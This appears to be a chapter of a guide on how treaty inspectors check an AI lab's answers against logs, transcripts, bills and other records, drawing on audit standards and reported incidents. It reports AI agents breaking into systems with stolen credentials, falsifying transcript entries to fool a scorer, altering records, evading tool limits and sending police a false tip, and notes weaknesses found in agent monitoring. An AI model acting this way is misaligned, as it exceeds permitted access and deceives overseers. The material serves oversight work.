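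An inspector can test a staff member's account by asking who she talked to about the matter at the time. If she names a colleague she spoke to on Friday, a second inspector can interview him before the two have a chance to compare accounts over lunch.

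## Checking answers against the lab's records

The colleague may confirm the researcher's story, but both of them could be wrong, so the inspector still has to compare their answers with what the lab's computers recorded that night.

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Under one of these, AS 1105, *Audit Evidence*, auditors may question anyone with relevant knowledge, but inquiry of company personnel, "by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to support a conclusion about whether a control works. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a second signature on large payments. The invented lab's approval rule is also a control, so even if thirty managers all said they read every request, their answers would not be enough to show that the rule works.

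Under the international auditing standard ISA 500, an answer may reveal that something is wrong, but it ordinarily can't establish on its own that nothing is. A manager's admission that a timer approves her requests is important evidence, but if she says that no timer exists, the inspector has to check the software.

Under the American standard, evidence counts as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company or when the auditor obtains it directly, so company records aren't automatically better than what people say. Auditors who rely on information the company produced must also test whether it is accurate and complete. A spreadsheet of runs that the lab emails to an inspector is therefore more like another answer from the lab than a check on what its staff said.

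### What each record can confirm

| Record | Claim it can confirm | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | When a run started, how many chips it used, and from which account | Cluster staff |
| Agent transcript | What instructions an agent received and which commands it issued | The team that maintains the agent tools |
| Code history | What changed in the code, and when | Staff who run the code server |
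| Experiment tracker | Which model and data a run used, and how it scored | The research team |
| Internal computing bill | How much computing a team used in a month | Finance staff, or a cloud company for rented chips |
| Messages | What one person told another, and when | The IT department |
| Door log | When someone entered a building | Building security, or the landlord |

The scheduler log is the best evidence of a run's size and start time, because the scheduler needs both to allocate chips. It is much weaker evidence of who was responsible, because agents can use people's accounts. An inspector can also misread the times, since many systems use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), as the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in did. A run logged as starting at 01:50 UTC on a Wednesday in July started at 18:50 on Tuesday in San Francisco. A manager who says she approved it that evening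 before leaving the office could be right, even if the log seems to put the run in the middle of the night.

An agent transcript may contain a researcher's exact instruction, which no other record is likely to have. But inspectors shouldn't take an agent's description of events as fact, because an agent that writes "approval obtained" may have misread a message. Transcripts can also have gaps and false entries, as investigators found at OpenAI.

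Code history stores each change with an author, a date and a short description. The change is good evidence, but these details are less reliable. In Git, the most widely used software for this, the contributor's computer supplies the name and date, and the contributor writes the description. METR found that during the Hugging Face break-in, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and described it as something harmless. In simulations by Anthropic, agents altered records, hid code changes and mislabelled transcripts. Inspectors should therefore read the change itself and use the time recorded by the server that received it.

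An experiment tracker is software that stores each run's settings and scores so that researchers can compare them. It could show that a run labelled "data check" spent nine days training a model. However, it covers only runs whose code sends it data, and researchers can often rename or delete entries. They may have good reasons, such as clearing away failed attempts. If the scheduler log shows a nine-day run and the tracker has no entries for those days, the inspector can ask staff why.

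Computing bills are useful because the teams that pay them have a reason to check them, and will probably complain if they're charged for chips they didn't use. Suppose the runs in the scheduler log for March add up to 1.9 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), but the bills add up to 2 million. The missing 100,000 chip-hours would be enough to run 4,000 chips for 25 hours. A team may have reserved chips and left them idle, or someone may have removed a run from the log. The inspector should compare totals for the whole lab, because a run charged to the wrong team would create mismatches in two teams' figures without changing the total.

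Messages can show what someone knew before a run began, but outsiders easily misunderstand them. METR's investigators repeatedly saw "PHASEONE" in messages between OpenAI's agents and thought it was a stage of a project. They learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name. A message may also carry the wrong name. One of those agents accidentally posted under another's name, and at least 19 agents later published keys for signing their messages cryptographically. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An employee's work account is harder to imitate than a name on an improvised message board, but an agent with access to the account can send messages from it.

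A door log can help test a claim of spoken approval. The researcher who disguised her Friday run as a restart said her manager had told her to go ahead as he was leaving. If his badge never opened a door that day, the conversation probably didn't happen as she described it. But a colleague may have held the door for him, and many systems don't log people on their way out. Even a complete log could only place them both in the same building.

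### From an answer to a result

To use these records fairly, inspectors need to follow the same steps for every answer:

1. Fix the claim. Turn the answer into a statement that a record could contradict, and write down beforehand what would count as a contradiction.
2. Obtain the record from a system that the witness doesn't control.
3. Compare the two.
4. Classify the result as agreement, conflict or no record.

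Suppose a manager says she read a request on Tuesday evening and approved it at about eleven. The inspector writes down the claim as "she opened the request before its status changed at 23:05". The approval entry doesn't show whether she did, because a timer could have produced the same entry. The web server behind the approval form should have a separate log of who opened each page, so the inspector asks the IT department for it and watches a member of staff retrieve it. Her answer is consistent with the log if her account opened the request at 22:58, but not if it first did so on Wednesday.

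The inspector should settle the exact wording of an answer before checking it against the log. Otherwise, a vague answer such as "I dealt with it on Tuesday" could agree with almost anything in the log.

None of the three results proves honesty or guilt.

| Result | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The witness told the truth | She had seen the record and fitted her answer to it, or someone altered the record to match |
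| Conflict | She forgot, or the record has the wrong time or name | She lied, or someone altered the record |
| No record | The system never stored one, or deleted it on schedule | Someone destroyed it, or did the work where nothing would record it |

An answer that matches a record is stronger evidence if the witness couldn't have known what the record contained, which is one reason to show documents last. Inspectors also need to check whether several records have the same origin. Suppose the timer changes a request's status to "approved", and the software then emails the team and copies the manager's name into the experiment tracker. The inspector would find three matching records, all produced by the timer.

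When a log conflicts with what witnesses say, the inspector should check more of the log or consult another source. If every entry differs from the witnesses' accounts by seven hours, the log probably uses a different time zone. If only one entry differs, the inspector could check the manager's phone records or ask the engineer on duty.

When a record is missing, the inspector should check whether similar records are missing too. A lab that deletes all transcripts after 90 days will have none from January by June. But suppose the lab has kept 96% of its transcripts, and those of 5 of the 14 runs under investigation are missing. If each transcript had an independent 4% chance of going missing, a loss that large would happen less than once in 6,000 times. Computers tend to lose records in batches, though, and one faulty disk could account for all five. The inspector should therefore ask whether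 unrelated transcripts from the same machine disappeared too before treating the gap as suspicious.

Inspectors should report how many answers had each of the three results. If they left out answers without a record, a lab that destroyed its worst records would look better than one that kept them.

### Four hundred large runs

Suppose a lab declares that agents started 15% of its large runs last quarter. The scheduler log appears to support this: it lists 400 such runs, 60 from agents' accounts and 340 from employees' accounts. But an agent can use an employee's account, so the inspector picks 40 of the 340 runs at random and asks each account's owner, "What did you do to start this run?" According to the owners, agents started 14 of the 40, or 35%.

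If the same share applies to all 340, agents started about 119 of them. Adding the 60 from agent accounts changes the estimate for all large runs from 15% to about 45%:

(60 + 0.35 × 340) / 400 ≈ 0.45

The log could be accurate, and whoever wrote the declaration may have been honest. That person counted accounts, but the inspector wanted to know who or what issued the start command.

Another draw of 40 runs might have included 10 that agents started, or 18. A standard 95% interval allows for this and puts the true share of the 340 that agents started between 22% and 50%. That would mean agents started between about 34% and 58% of all large runs. Even the lower figure is more than twice what the lab declared. But if an agreement barred agents from starting more than half of the large runs, 40 answers would be too few to tell whether the lab had complied.

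That calculation treats the 40 runs as 40 independent pieces of information. If several belong to the same person, they aren't independent, because someone who lets an agent start one run probably lets it start others. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent answers the sample is worth:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per owner, and r measures how alike one owner's runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs from different owners) to 1 (all the same). If the 40 runs belong to ten people with four each, and r is 0.5, they give as much information as 16 independent answers, and the range widens to between about 17% and 59% of the 340. If r is 1, the inspector learned nothing from anyone's second, third or fourth run, and the sample is equivalent to ten independent answers.

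The inspector could draw only one run per owner, but would then have to give more weight to owners with many runs. Asking about all 340 may be simpler, since the question is short. That would remove sampling error, but not mistakes and lies in the answers.

People often misjudge how much they rely on technology, so the owners' answers need checking too. For each of the 40 runs, the inspector looks for an agent transcript that contains the start command, or a log showing that the owner typed it. The results might look like this:

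| Owner's answer | Record agrees | Record conflicts | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent started it (14 runs) | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| I started it myself (26 runs) | 20 | 3 | 3 |

According to the lab's records, agents started 14 runs. The owners' answers give the same total, but not the same 14 runs, because four owners were wrong about who started theirs. Those who wrongly said "I did" may have thought that telling an agent to start a run counts as starting it, or their manager may have asked them to keep the number of agent-started runs down.

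That leaves five runs with no record. If the inspector believes their owners, agents started 16 of the 40, and the estimate for all large runs rises to 49%. If agents started all five, it rises to 55%. The inspector should report both figures and also check some of the 60 runs from agent accounts, because an employee could have used one of those accounts.

### Six days at OpenAI

The closest real example of this kind of checking is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

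OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about that period, on topics such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or the full extent of the security breach. They could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves, and they couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had blocked even its own researchers from using. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data it gave them.

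OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then roughly 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators checked 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. A larger test by OpenAI suggested that the selected transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

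OpenAI then selected the tests from those dates that mentioned the board, a simpler rule, and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced another random sample of messages and concluded that the agents in these transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Inspectors should copy this test. It worked because OpenAI's systems stored the messages separately from the transcripts, so the investigators could use one record to look for gaps in the other. At the invented lab, an inspector could draw 100 jobs from the computing bills and look for each in the scheduler log.

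The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained entries that didn't match what the agent had done. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, but its search missed some cases, and it can't rule out subtler ones. An inspector can't assume that a transcript is right when it conflicts with a witness's account.

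Most of the transcripts were also missing a little activity. Some ended early, and others had lost recent entries when the agent's working environment reset. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

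On 6 July, the day before it approved restarting the experiments, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory. This made sense as a repair, but it destroyed important evidence, because by OpenAI's own account it erased every message that agents had left in the old copy. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. For the rest, they had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

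OpenAI also assured METR that it had removed nothing from the transcripts. Under the auditors' rule, this assurance is only a company's answer to a question. METR handled it well by telling readers which statements came from OpenAI. METR didn't check OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI had hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate that report's key findings.

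The AI agents that did most of the investigators' analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR didn't catch any of them lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

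Treaty inspectors would probably face the same problem. They could use models from several developers and compare the results. They could also mix in transcripts with known violations to see how many the AI reviewers find.

Critics objected to OpenAI's terms, which let the company remove any non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although a private version contained more than a hundred. Some argued that nobody should call such a report independent, especially when the investigators need the company's goodwill to get access next time. Others thought the team was too small and the period it examined too short, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and broke further into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. One critic argued that when the investigators learned that the agents had begun coordinating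 before the period their data covered, they should have withdrawn or at least emphasised this gap much more.

METR answers some of these objections in the report. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it, and that the company was forthcoming and twice invited the team back to see more data. It also says the team could not have done the work in the time available without AI. The investigators admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

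The answer about redactions is only partly satisfying, because readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. But if the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. These terms may be acceptable for a voluntary investigation, but a treaty would need to let inspectors choose the dates and records, and order a lab to preserve evidence before it repairs anything. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also called on the companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to deeper investigation.

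### Records that nobody had read

A lab can also keep a record for months without anyone noticing what it contains. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed four kinds of unwanted behaviour by its Claude models. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had minimal impact.

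Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it had seen someone matching a description and left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic has notified each agency involved. Without such a notice, a police department could keep an anonymous tip on file for months with no reason to suspect that an AI wrote it.

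Even Anthropic took months to notice an earlier incident. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during three cybersecurity tests. SecurityWeek reports that the company found these cases after scanning about 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access. That review missed a separate batch containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates the fourth incident to January and puts the number of transcripts Anthropic eventually scanned at roughly 481 million.

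Anthropic's staff could honestly have told an inspector in the spring that they knew of no such incident. The company had a transcript showing that one had occurred, but nobody had found it. The first search missed it because it covered only the transcripts in which Anthropic expected to find a problem. OpenAI's first selection for METR had a similar weakness.

A lab that scans hundreds of millions of transcripts can give most of them only a quick automated look. METR used about $300 worth of computing for each of its 1,300 transcripts. At that rate, analysing 481 million would cost almost $150 billion. The comparison is crude, because most transcripts are presumably much shorter than those from the break-in, and METR analysed its own in many ways.

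Automatic alerts can help, but they miss things too. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. A lack of alerts therefore doesn't prove that nothing went wrong, and an inspector who is told "we had no alerts" should ask what the monitoring system covers and when anyone last tested it.

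When a staff member says "we log everything", the inspector should ask who has read the logs and when. At the invented lab, a researcher might mention that one of her agents finished a week's work in an afternoon last March, and that she never found out how. The inspector can then ask for that transcript, which perhaps nobody has read in full, and read it from beginning to end.
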